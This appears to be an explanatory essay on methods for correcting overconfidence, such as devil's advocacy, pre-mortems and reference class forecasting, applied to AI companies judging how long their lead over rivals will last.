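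Van Riper later called on the command to explain publicly how the game had influenced its thinking about effects-based operations, according to OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*. This approach means planning attacks around their expected effects on the enemy's whole system. The command dropped it in 2008 under a new head, General James Mattis, and the Pentagon closed the command in 2011. Anderson and Dilegge (2015) wrote in *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the command's credibility never recovered from the game, though Gary Anderson had been a member of the red team and so wasn't a neutral observer.

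Suppose an AI company's staff compare their best model with a competitor's, and the competitor's wins. They can decide that the test was unrepresentative, or that their own model needs another week of adjustment, and run the test again. Each decision may be sensible, but if they make such changes only after a bad result, the comparison will tend to favour their model. The company can prevent this by fixing the rules in advance and giving someone outside the model team the power to refuse changes.

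### Does assigned dissent improve judgment?

Both defence cases involved a good deal of politics. Laboratory experiments are better at isolating the effect of the dissent itself.

In 1990 Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier experiments. In a typical experiment, everyone received an expert's recommendation on a business problem, and some people also received a devil's advocate's criticism of it. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise his finding that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. Schwenk's results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared the two techniques directly in a later experiment with 25 groups on a planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate identified better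 assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, suspected that people respond differently to a critic who is only playing a part. An earlier experiment by her group had suggested that a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for their original view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared four kinds of dissenter. One sincerely disagreed with the group. The other three played devil's advocate, and the group knew that the advocate believed the assigned position, knew that she didn't, or didn't know what she thought. All four made the same arguments, as Nemeth explains in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

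The groups with the sincere dissenter did better than those with any of the devil's advocates, judged by the number and quality of their solutions. Even an advocate known to believe her own argument had less effect than the sincere dissenter, so sincerity alone cannot explain the difference. Being given the role seems to weaken the argument. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that this is because people cannot properly argue with someone who is pretending.

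Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible because Schwenk compared assigned criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth compared it with real disagreement. An assigned critic may therefore be better than none but worse than a colleague who really disagrees. Neither study directly tested judgments of relative standing, and estimating a lead correctly is a different task from coming up with more solutions.

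Real disagreement can also do harm. De Dreu and Weingart pooled studies of teams and found that those that disagreed more about the task tended to perform somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.23. This doesn't prove that arguing hurt them, because teams that are already failing have more to argue about. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) pooled a larger set of studies and found a correlation close to zero. An AI company that wants to test its belief in a six-month lead should probably look for employees who already doubt it, and protect them from the resentment that Nemeth says dissenters often face. If it cannot find any, it can appoint a devil's advocate.

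### Tests in intelligence agencies

American intelligence agencies made such methods routine after they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They train analysts in structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for questioning a conclusion. These include devil's advocacy, the Team A/Team B exercise, and listing the assumptions behind a judgment and checking each one.

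In a pilot study, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*) read 63 intelligence papers, 18 of which visibly used at least one structured technique. These 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. Most of the 18 relied on alternative scenarios, and only one presented a Team A/Team B exercise. Artner and colleagues liked how fully that paper developed two competing hypotheses about a foreign country's politics, but they could not tell whether its analysts really disagreed or had been told to take sides. Nemeth's experiment suggests that this difference matters.

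The pilot study could not show whether the techniques made the papers more accurate. Agencies checked samples of their work for clear reasoning and good use of sources, but did not check whether the judgments turned out to be right. The few earlier experiments gave mixed results. One, published in 2000, found that a structured way of testing hypotheses markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one trial and had little effect in another. Artner and colleagues also cite academic studies in which a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the hypothesis they already preferred.

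In analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list every plausible explanation, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. In a later experiment, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave the same probability problem to intelligence analysts who had just learned the method and to others from the same intake who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate.

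### Independent directors and overconfident chief executives

A company's directors can refuse to approve a plan or dismiss the chief executive who proposed it, while a devil's advocate can only argue. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on financial reporting. The main American stock exchanges also began to require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, who have no other significant ties to the company.

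Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, treated these changes as a natural experiment. They counted chief executives as overconfident if they held on to stock options they could have cashed in for a large profit, a sign that they expected the share price to keep rising. After the changes, their companies cut investment and risk, paid higher dividends and did better out of acquisitions. Operating performance and market value also improved. Overconfident chief executives whose companies already met the new requirements before 2002 showed no such change, which makes an economy-wide cause less likely.

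Later research found that overconfident chief executives continued to manage earnings after the reform, through accounting adjustments and the timing of discretionary expenses, so some of the improvement in reported results may not have built long-term value. However, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions* that overconfident executives were more likely to be sued by shareholders, and that the reform reduced this risk.

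The reform clearly passes the test on decisions, but the evidence on beliefs is indirect. The researchers inferred the executives' confidence from their personal investments and did not ask for their forecasts. The executives may have become more realistic, or they may have stayed just as optimistic and lost some votes. The kind of overconfidence also differs, because an executive can overestimate her own company without having a view on how it ranks against competitors. An AI company's independent directors could still ask for evidence of a claimed lead before approving a release that depends on it.

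### Simulated AI races

War games about AI let people experience a race without the real danger. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies that develop increasingly powerful systems and may compete or cooperate. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games (almost 200 hours of play) that they and other facilitators had run since 2020. Teams commonly raced one another, and some secretly broke agreements to cooperate. The games almost never ended well unless players with strong incentives to compete managed to coordinate.

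The games do not show that the players were too sure of winning, because a player can have a reason to race even if she thinks she will probably lose. A player who thinks she has a 30% chance of winning if she races and a 10% chance if she slows down has a reason to race, as does a player who puts the chances at 80% and 50%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not measure players' belief that they could win, before or after the games. Their account of how the games affected players rests on the facilitators' impressions, and they left the participants' own evaluations to a later publication.

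Researchers have taken before-and-after measurements in related settings. In *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), 256 Australian students answered a survey before a competition on social media manipulation, and 83 completed one afterwards. The researchers compared answers from the same people to see whether attitudes to misinformation had shifted. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people with a machine learning background rated their agreement with statements about AI before and after a short reading. The readings did not change their beliefs significantly.

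*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports polls of an audience at Harvard University. After the event, people gave higher estimates of the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival, and the share who were very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%. Nobody can yet check those estimates, so the polls cannot show whether the audience became better informed or just more certain.

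A race game could do better because it has a winner. Before play, the organisers could privately ask each team for its chance of winning. If four teams answered 40%, 40%, 35% and 25%, the total would be 140%, so together they would have overplaced themselves by 40 points. The organisers could ask again halfway through, after each team had seen some of its rivals' moves, and calculate Brier scores at the end. If every game had four teams and one winner, a team that always answered 25% would score about 0.19 on average, so a higher average would mean the teams had judged their chances less accurately than if they had treated everyone as equal. With four teams each, 43 games would yield 172 forecasts before play began. The organisers would also need to collect the final answers before anyone left the room, because two-thirds of the students who answered the first survey in the Australian competition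 did not complete the second.

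## Pre-mortems

In a pre-mortem, everyone on the team must assume that their plan has already failed and write down why, so no critic is alone as a devil's advocate is. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method with his colleagues and brought it to a wide business audience through his Harvard Business Review article *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). He argued that projects often fail because people keep quiet about their doubts during planning.

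### Klein's procedure

A typical pre-mortem takes place at the start of a project and has five steps.

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, without talking. They include reasons they would normally be too tactful to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has yet given, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
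5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

When participants write their reasons in silence, the most talkative people can't choose the subject for everyone else. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, which stops the first speaker from covering everything on the others' lists.

The method should work partly because it changes how a critic looks to her colleagues. Someone who raises a problem in an ordinary planning meeting may seem disloyal, but in a pre-mortem she is doing what the leader asked, and spotting a problem that nobody else has noticed makes her look clever. McDermott (2023), who took part in one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate, remembers feeling she had to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room. Klein also describes a project to supply software to military planners.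 A man who had sat silently through a long opening meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention.

Treating the failure as certain should also help, because the team then only has to explain it. A team that asks what might go wrong can spend the meeting arguing about whether failure is likely.

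### Longer lists of reasons

Klein's article cites one piece of research, a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. *The premortem*, Collins's review of the evidence, reports that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. Klein made a much stronger claim, that the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" increased by 30%. If someone lists thirteen reasons instead of ten, the extra three may include the one that later makes the project fail, or they may be useless.

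The stronger version has spread to EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a guide for the contractors that run the US Department of Energy's facilities. EFCOG also reviewed 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site, which identified 1,232 risks, or about 32 per session. Of the 425 risks that ended up in the official registers of the site's projects, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems and the rest from later reviews of each part of the project.

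That comparison favours the pre-mortem because it always came first. The later reviewers could only add what the team had missed, so they never got credit for the obvious risks. EFCOG also found that the two methods turned up serious and minor risks in similar proportions. The Savannah River records show that a team can fill a register in half a day, but they don't show that the pre-mortem finds more risks than another method would have found in its place.

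Gallop and Bischoff published a fairer comparison in 2016. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the pre-mortem or ordinary brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to upgrade a torpedo that exploded only on contact by fitting a proximity fuse, which would set it off near a target. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to spot the risks that people had missed in the historical project the exercise was based on.

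This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem improves the quality of the reasons and not just their number. The experiment had only about 17 to 25 teams, though, since 101 people took part. Gallop reports in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a dissertation on the same research, that the pre-mortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests, so the advantage may not have extended to everything the researchers measured.

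Other experiments have compared the pre-mortem with a more similar method, in which people think through the worst case. When 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons. In another experiment, with 82 people, the pre-mortem produced more reasons when the plan was complex and unfamiliar. Treating failure as certain therefore seems to help on some tasks and make little difference on others.

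### Lower confidence

Most experiments on pre-mortems have measured people's confidence in a plan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010), Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 students to assess a plan for locking down a university during an H1N1 flu epidemic. Collins reports that students who imagined the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence as those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. Nobody carried out the plan, so it is unknown whether the students were right to lose or regain confidence. Klein also helped test his own method, which makes independent results more valuable.

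Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also tested pre-mortems, using 53 students and a plan for handling a security breach at their university. Some students imagined that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure. A second experiment, with 43 students, detected no difference between doing the exercise alone and doing it in a group, although a study that small could easily miss a real difference.

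*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports the largest test, four studies with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted the results of basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set themselves a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they could solve. They then imagined a good, bad or unspecified outcome and listed at least two reasons for it, while some control participants skipped the exercise. Imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also made people more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. The study appears in the Academy of Management Proceedings (2022), and a fuller journal article does not seem to have followed.

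At least one of Gandhi and colleagues' questions asked people which quarter of the field they expected to finish in. Of the measurements in these experiments, this comes closest to relative standing. However, Gandhi and colleagues report confidence ratings, not comparisons with where people actually finished, so the results show that people placed themselves lower, but not whether they placed themselves more accurately.

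Lowering everyone's confidence equally is a poor remedy by itself. Suppose a pre-mortem lowers every team's confidence by ten points. A team that says 80% when its true chance of success is 60% will drop to 70%, and its expected Brier score will improve from 0.28 to 0.25. But a team that is right to say 80% will also drop to 70%, and its expected score will worsen from 0.16 to 0.17. The drop may also come mostly from imagining failure, rather than from the reasons people write down. *Insightful or Wishful*, a study of lawyers' forecasts by Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), cites several experiments in which simply imagining an event made people think it more likely.

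### Do plans and results improve?

In one of the few experiments to measure how pre-mortems affect performance, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises. They checked their plans with a short pre-mortem for half of the exercises and with the usual military method for the other half. With the pre-mortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or to finish. The cadets saw within minutes how well their plans worked, but leaders planning a year of AI development will wait much longer to learn whether their pre-mortem helped.

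Evidence from longer projects is less encouraging. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that were spending a year building video games. On average, a team listed 17.8 different reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Many of the reasons were about games being too complicated, such as having too many levels, yet few teams simplified their designs. Gandhi and colleagues also gave their participants a chance to act, for instance by doing research or revising a prediction, and found no difference between those who had done a pre-mortem and those who had not.

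Military planners have also used the method. Paul Van Riper, who had commanded the Red force in Millennium Challenge, introduced it to a colleague, Miller, who led an outside red team that reviewed strategies and concepts for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. In an article for the Atlantic Council, Miller and a co-author claim that in a couple of dozen reviews, the red team and the sponsors always learned something new from the pre-mortem. Miller led the team and so is not a neutral judge, and learning something new does not show that the strategies improved.

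### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

A lawyer preparing for trial is more like a company in a race than a student reviewing someone else's epidemic plan is, because she has an opponent and a strong interest in winning, and she eventually learns the result. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked American lawyers to pick a case they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months, state the least they would count as a win, and give the probability of achieving it. The researchers later learned the outcomes of 481 cases.

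On average the lawyers put their chances at 64% and achieved their goals in about 57% of cases. But the 65 lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less underestimated them, predicting about 27% on average and succeeding nearly half the time. Lawyers with more than ten years' experience were no better calibrated than the others.

The researchers tried to reduce the overconfidence by asking 212 of the lawyers to give reasons why they might fail before stating a probability. They did not ask the other 269 for reasons first. The average estimate was 64.3% in both groups. Eighteen of the 212 would not give any reasons. Among the least hopeful lawyers, those who had given reasons were better calibrated, but their average estimate was almost the same as the others' (28% against 26%). The difference in calibration therefore came from how their cases turned out, not from a change in what they believed.

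This was not a full pre-mortem, because the lawyers considered why they might fail instead of imagining that they had failed and explaining why, they did not hear each other's reasons, and nobody asked them to revise their plans. Klein's method might still have worked with them, but the result casts doubt on the idea that thinking of objections is enough to make people realistic. In earlier laboratory studies, people who considered the weaknesses of a case became less biased, but the researchers had assigned them simulated cases. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that people resist such prompts more when the case is their own. The founders of an AI company have at least as much invested in their forecasts as a trial lawyer has in a case.

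When the researchers sorted the first reason each lawyer gave for a possible loss, 37.5% concerned the facts of the case and 24.8% the judge or jury. Only 3.2% concerned the skill, experience or preparation of either side's lawyers. Even when asked directly how they could lose, very few lawyers first mentioned that their opponent might be better than they were. Moore and his colleagues found that company founders neglected their competitors in the same way.

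The lawyers' memories were also inaccurate. After the cases ended, about 66% said they had achieved their goal, although only 57% had. An organisation should therefore write down its forecast before holding a pre-mortem, because it may later remember a more modest one.

### A pre-mortem for an AI developer

Suppose a company believes that its coding model is six months ahead of its nearest rival's. Relying on that lead, it plans to spend three months on safety testing before its next release. The chief executive calls together the people who know the plan best, along with a customer who uses both companies' models. EFCOG recommends including a "wild card" of this kind from outside the project. She first collects each person's private estimate of the lead in months, and then reads out a statement:

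> It is a year from now. Our rival has overtaken us, and our largest customers have left. Write down why.

After ten minutes of silence, they take turns to read out their reasons. The list might include these:

| Who gives it | Reason for the failure | What the company can check | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | We measured our lead on a test that we had trained for. | How both public models do on new tasks under the same conditions | How good the rival's unreleased model is |
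| Data centre manager | Our new computing capacity arrived four months late. | The building schedule and the supplier's record | How much capacity the rival is adding |
| Researcher | Our main training run was going badly, and nobody told the board. | The run's results so far | Whether the rival's runs were going any better |
| Recruiter | Several of our best engineers left for the rival. | Who has received offers and who is unhappy | How much the engineers would help the rival |
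| Customer | The rival's model was already better at the work we do. | The customer's own results with both models | Whether other customers would agree |
| Product manager | The rival had a stronger model all along and was waiting to release it. | Almost nothing | Whether it is true |

The evaluation engineer may have doubted the test for months without finding a good moment to say so. A pre-mortem is good at bringing out information like her reason for doubting it, which someone in the company already has but has kept from the people in charge out of tact or fear. The company can then check her doubt by running both models on new tasks. If it finds that its lead is closer to two months than six, the leaders will have a better estimate, which they should trust because of the new test rather than the gloomy mood of the meeting.

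The product manager's reason is different because nobody in the room can confirm or rule it out. People who have all heard the same rumours can list many of them, and a rumour may seem more credible once it is written down. The company might ask what the rival would have to do differently if it had a stronger model in reserve, and look for signs of that, but the pre-mortem itself cannot show whether such a model exists.

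The chief executive should also watch for the pattern that Gandhi and colleagues found, in which a team blames its imagined defeat on things outside its control, such as chip shortages or bad luck. A team that does this learns little about its own mistakes. A rival's ability is also outside the team's control, but it belongs on the list. She could ask everyone for at least one cause of defeat that the company could have prevented and one that concerns the rival's strengths. No experiment has tested that instruction, but it addresses both the self-serving excuses in Gandhi's studies and the lawyers' silence about their opponents.

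The choice of failure also matters, because a story about being overtaken lowers every estimate of the lead, even a correct one. The chief executive could therefore hold a second session about the opposite failure, in which the company rushed out a model with a serious flaw because it feared a rival that turned out to be far behind. She would then collect the private estimates again. If they drop after the first session and rise after the second, the participants are responding to the stories and have little evidence about the lead either way.

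## Forecasting from the outside view

A pre-mortem changes people's confidence by having them imagine one future for their own plan. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets the plan aside and looks up how similar past plans, called the reference class, turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the idea, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a routine for large construction projects.

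Most planners instead list the steps of their own project, estimate each one and add up the estimates. The total leaves out anything they have not thought of, such as a contractor going bankrupt or a change of government. The final costs of past projects include the effects of such surprises, even if nobody recorded the cause.

### Correcting a construction budget

Suppose a city's engineers estimate that a new tram line will cost £100 million. The city can check the figure in four steps.

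1. **Choose the class.** The city finds ten finished tram lines for which it knows both the final cost and the estimate at the same stage of planning.
2. **Plot the outcomes.** It calculates how far each line went over its estimate and puts the results in order: −5%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 110%.
3. **Place the present case.** Unless the engineers can show that their line is unusual, the city assumes that it could fall anywhere on the list with equal probability.
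4. **Read off the correction.** Five of the ten lines went over by 15% or less, so a city that accepts a 50% risk of overspending adds 15% to the estimate. Eight went over by 40% or less, so a city that accepts only a 20% risk adds 40%.

The budget is therefore £115 million or £140 million, depending on how much risk the city will take. The engineers' £100 million would have been enough for only two of the ten lines.

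Real reference classes are larger. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gives overruns for several kinds of project, measured against the estimate at final approval without any allowance for risk. For a £100 million estimate, they lead to these budgets:

| Reference class | Projects | Budget at a 50% risk of overspending | Budget at a 20% risk |
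|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, worldwide | 355 | £119m | £160m |
| Rail, UK only | 18 | £112m | £168m |
| Roads, worldwide | 977 | £116m | £147m |
| Roads, UK only | 202 | £118m | £137m |

A British railway planner might prefer the UK class because it is closer to her project, but it has only 18 projects, fewer than the 20 to 30 that the reviewers consider enough. A large class can also be unsuitable. The reviewers had data on 5,294 finished jobs from Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, but left them out of the class for new railways. The median job cost £650,000, and most were maintenance or small improvements.

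### Does the correction work?

In 2003 the UK became the first country to make the method compulsory for large public projects. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, looked at 107 major transport projects to see whether forecasts had improved. Her baseline was a 2002 government review of 50 large public projects, which had cost an average of 38% more than estimated. The 39 British projects in her own sample, all approved after 2003, exceeded their estimates by an average of 5%. The other 68 projects were American, and their planners had not used the method.

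Some of the fall from 38% to 5% follows from arithmetic. The method makes budgets bigger, and Park measured overruns against budgets that included the allowance for risk, so the average overrun would have fallen even if the method had not changed what any project cost. The forecasts improved, which is the method's purpose, but this does not mean that the government saved money.

The two groups of projects also differ. The government had not kept the records of the older projects, so Park had only the published average, which covered public procurement in general. Of her 39 later projects, 35 were roads. In the government's 2020 data, British roads went over their estimates by 20% on average and railways by 39%, so a sample made up mostly of roads would show smaller overruns under any method. Park also counted only projects finished before 2019, which leaves out cancelled projects and those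 still under construction. These probably include some of the worst.

Planners of the American projects used Monte Carlo simulation, which adds up a project's uncertain costs thousands of times with random values to see how the total varies. These projects went over budget by 7.7% on average, not much more than the British ones. Since the American planners did not use the British method, part of the British improvement may have had other causes. However, American budgets were supposed to be more generous. They were meant to be enough for 70% of projects but were enough for only 53%, while British budgets were meant to be enough for 50% and were enough for 62%. When Park raised the British budgets to the American standard, the difference in average overrun was statistically significant for all projects together (p = 0.03), but not at the usual 5% level for roads alone (p = 0.09).

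Even with the correction, forecasts for any single project remained very uncertain. The British results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. A reference class can remove a bias shared by many forecasts without showing which projects will go badly.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) used data from real projects to compare reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, which extrapolates from the money spent and work done so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time. The 2020 government review cites similar results for 420 buildings in Turkey, where the method did best in the early stages of a project. A study in Iceland was inconclusive.

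Park objects that researchers run tests of this kind on completed projects. Such a test can show that the arithmetic would have given a better estimate, but not how officials behave when they know that somebody will correct their estimates.

The government review concluded that the method beats other methods only if the past projects are similar, the project is large enough and there are enough past cases. It recommended combining the outside view with a detailed estimate of the project itself. Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that wrote the review, also supplied much of the data, including Flyvbjerg's database, so it had an interest in finding that the method worked.

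### When the estimate is a deliberate understatement

Some planners knowingly underestimate costs because the government might fund someone else's project if they published the real figure. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that reference class forecasting had little potential where political and economic pressure was the main cause of bad estimates. But Kahneman told Park in 2015 that the method should reduce deliberate errors as well as honest ones, as long as an independent agency does the checking, because it uses past results instead of the planner's judgment.

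Park concludes that her results support Kahneman, since overruns fell in a sector where political pressure is strong. But she could not observe which of the earlier errors were deliberate. If most were honest, the same fall would fit Flyvbjerg's view equally well. She points out that privately financed projects, whose investors had little reason to understate costs, went over by only 1% before the change and by 9% after it, so the method had little to correct. That comparison rests on 11 projects before and 8 after.

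A planner can also game the correction. Suppose an official knows a bridge will cost £120 million, but the ministry will approve nothing above £100 million. If the ministry adds 20% to every estimate, the official can submit £83 million, which becomes about £100 million. The bridge then goes 44% over his estimate, and that overrun enters the record. If many officials do this, the next reference class will produce a larger correction, which the ministry will apply to honest planners too. Kahneman's independent agency would therefore need to check the original estimate as well as apply the correction.

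Public claims to lead in AI resemble the official's estimate, because the people who make them often gain from exaggeration. Suppose a company releases the best model on the market and tells investors that it is a year ahead. An investor cannot tell whether the chief executive believes this, but she can ignore the claim and look up how long earlier leaders stayed in front. This protects her better against exaggeration than the ministry's method, which multiplies the planner's own number.

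The company still has some influence over the forecast because it can announce its lead on whichever test suits its model, so the investor has to choose the measure herself. If the chief executive privately knows that the lead is two months, he has no false belief for the outside view to correct. The outside view can only protect the people who would have believed him, including rivals who might otherwise cut their safety testing to catch up.

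### How long does a lead in AI last?

When a new model takes the lead, its developer has to guess how long it will stay there. The developer can base that guess on how long past leads lasted, using data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 tests into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in 2026 it worked out which model had led at each date.

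OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, held the top place between then and June 2026. None held it for 100 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 was an outlier when it came out, but competition has also become much fiercer since. Either way, GPT-4's long lead is a poor guide to how long the next leader will stay ahead.

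To turn the median into a forecast, assume for now that a leader has the same chance of losing its place every week. Half of all leaders would then fall within seven weeks, half of the rest within another seven, and so on. If $m$ is the median lead, the chance of still leading after $t$ weeks is

$$P(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/m}$$

Six months is 26 weeks, or about 3.7 medians, and the chance of lasting that long is about 8%.

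A company's leaders would object that they don't care whether this particular model stays on top, since they may replace it themselves. OpenAI's o1 took first place from OpenAI's o1-mini, for example. They should therefore count how long a company stayed in front, whichever of its models was leading. The release dates and scores in Epoch's data give this record:

| Company in front | From | Until | Days |
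|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | still ahead in June 2026 | 180 or more |

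The median of the seven finished leads is 72 days, or about ten weeks, and the chance of still leading after 26 weeks rises to 17%. Leaving out the unfinished lead makes leads look shorter than they are, because long leads are more likely than short ones to be unfinished at the time of the count. Including it raises the median to 78 days and the chance to about 20%.

A chief executive who has just taken first place and feels 70% sure of holding it for six months is far more confident than the record justifies. Starting from the record would also make rivals' estimates consistent with one another. From 29 February 2024 to mid-June 2026, OpenAI led on about 80% of days, Anthropic on 15% and Google on 5%. If all three companies started from those figures, their estimates of their own chances of leading on a given day would sum to 100%, whereas the estimates of two chief executives who each believe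 they have a 70% chance sum to 140%.

### Three doubts about the 17%

The chance of losing the lead is probably not the same every week or for every company. If it were, about one lead in six (17%) would last 26 weeks. Two of the seven finished leads did, and the eighth, which is unfinished, may too. Three of OpenAI's four leads lasted about six months or longer, while none of the four held by Anthropic and Google lasted more than twelve weeks. The 17% estimate might therefore be too high for Google and too low for OpenAI.

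Both may be right, but each would be relying on four cases. A person who looks at the results before choosing a class can find one to support almost any belief she holds. The choice of class is even wider for governments. Epoch AI reports that American companies have made every leading model since 2023, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. A class of national leads from this period contains no case of a country losing first place, so a forecaster who simply used its base rate would put the chance of a change at zero. She would do better to choose the class before looking at the outcomes and then show how the answer changes with other reasonable classes.

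Conditions may also have changed since the past cases. The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. When every company improves faster, a given point lead disappears sooner, unless the leader speeds up more than the rest.

Some changes of leader also depend on very small differences. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored higher than OpenAI's previous best model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the same day, and it scored 0.3 points higher than Opus. Had OpenAI waited a day, Anthropic would have led for that day and split OpenAI's last stretch in the table in two. In June, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead by 161 points to 160. Epoch's later figures put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro ahead again, by 161.29 to 161.00. The margins of error run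 from about 158 to about 170 for both models, so nobody can tell from the index which is better. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, and says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

The most serious doubt concerns unreleased models. Epoch's record covers released models, so a company that takes first place in it may already be behind a rival that is still testing a better model. The record therefore helps to forecast who will be ahead in public, but it is much less useful for judging who is ahead in the laboratory. The laboratory lead matters more to a company deciding whether it has time for safety tests.

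Inside information can improve the forecast if people use it carefully. Suppose a company starts from 17%, or odds of about 0.2 to 1, and has a successor almost ready. If such a successor is three times as common among companies that keep the lead for six months as among those that lose it, the odds rise to about 0.6 to 1, or a 38% chance. But the figure of three is a guess and may well be too high, because most past leaders were also working on a successor, and the 17% already reflects the results of that work. The company should raise its estimate only if its next model is further along than previous leaders' next models were at the same point. Otherwise it is counting the same advantage twice and ignoring its rivals' next models.

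### Forecasts of the Soviet atomic bomb

After the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, American officials had to estimate how long a hidden rival would take to build its own. The historian Gordin describes how badly they did in *How Long Until Armageddon?* General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, said in September that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need five to twenty years, and in November he told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need fifteen to twenty if they worked in complete secrecy.

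Several physicists who had worked on the bomb expected a Soviet one sooner than Groves did. Many of them had met leading Soviet physicists before the war and thought them just as capable. Leo Szilard suggested six years in October 1945, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take about five. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Groves had overplaced his country by about three to six years in his September 1945 estimate.

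Groves made his mistake with better information than almost anyone else had. He knew how hard it had been to build the factories, and he knew the closely guarded secret that an organisation under his control had secured 97% of the world's known uranium. Industrialists who had worked on the project encouraged him. According to War on the Rocks, one of them, Rafferty, testified that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant like the American one for producing bomb material. In 1948 Groves wrote that they could not build a bomb within a decade even if America had sent them the complete blueprints at the end of the war.

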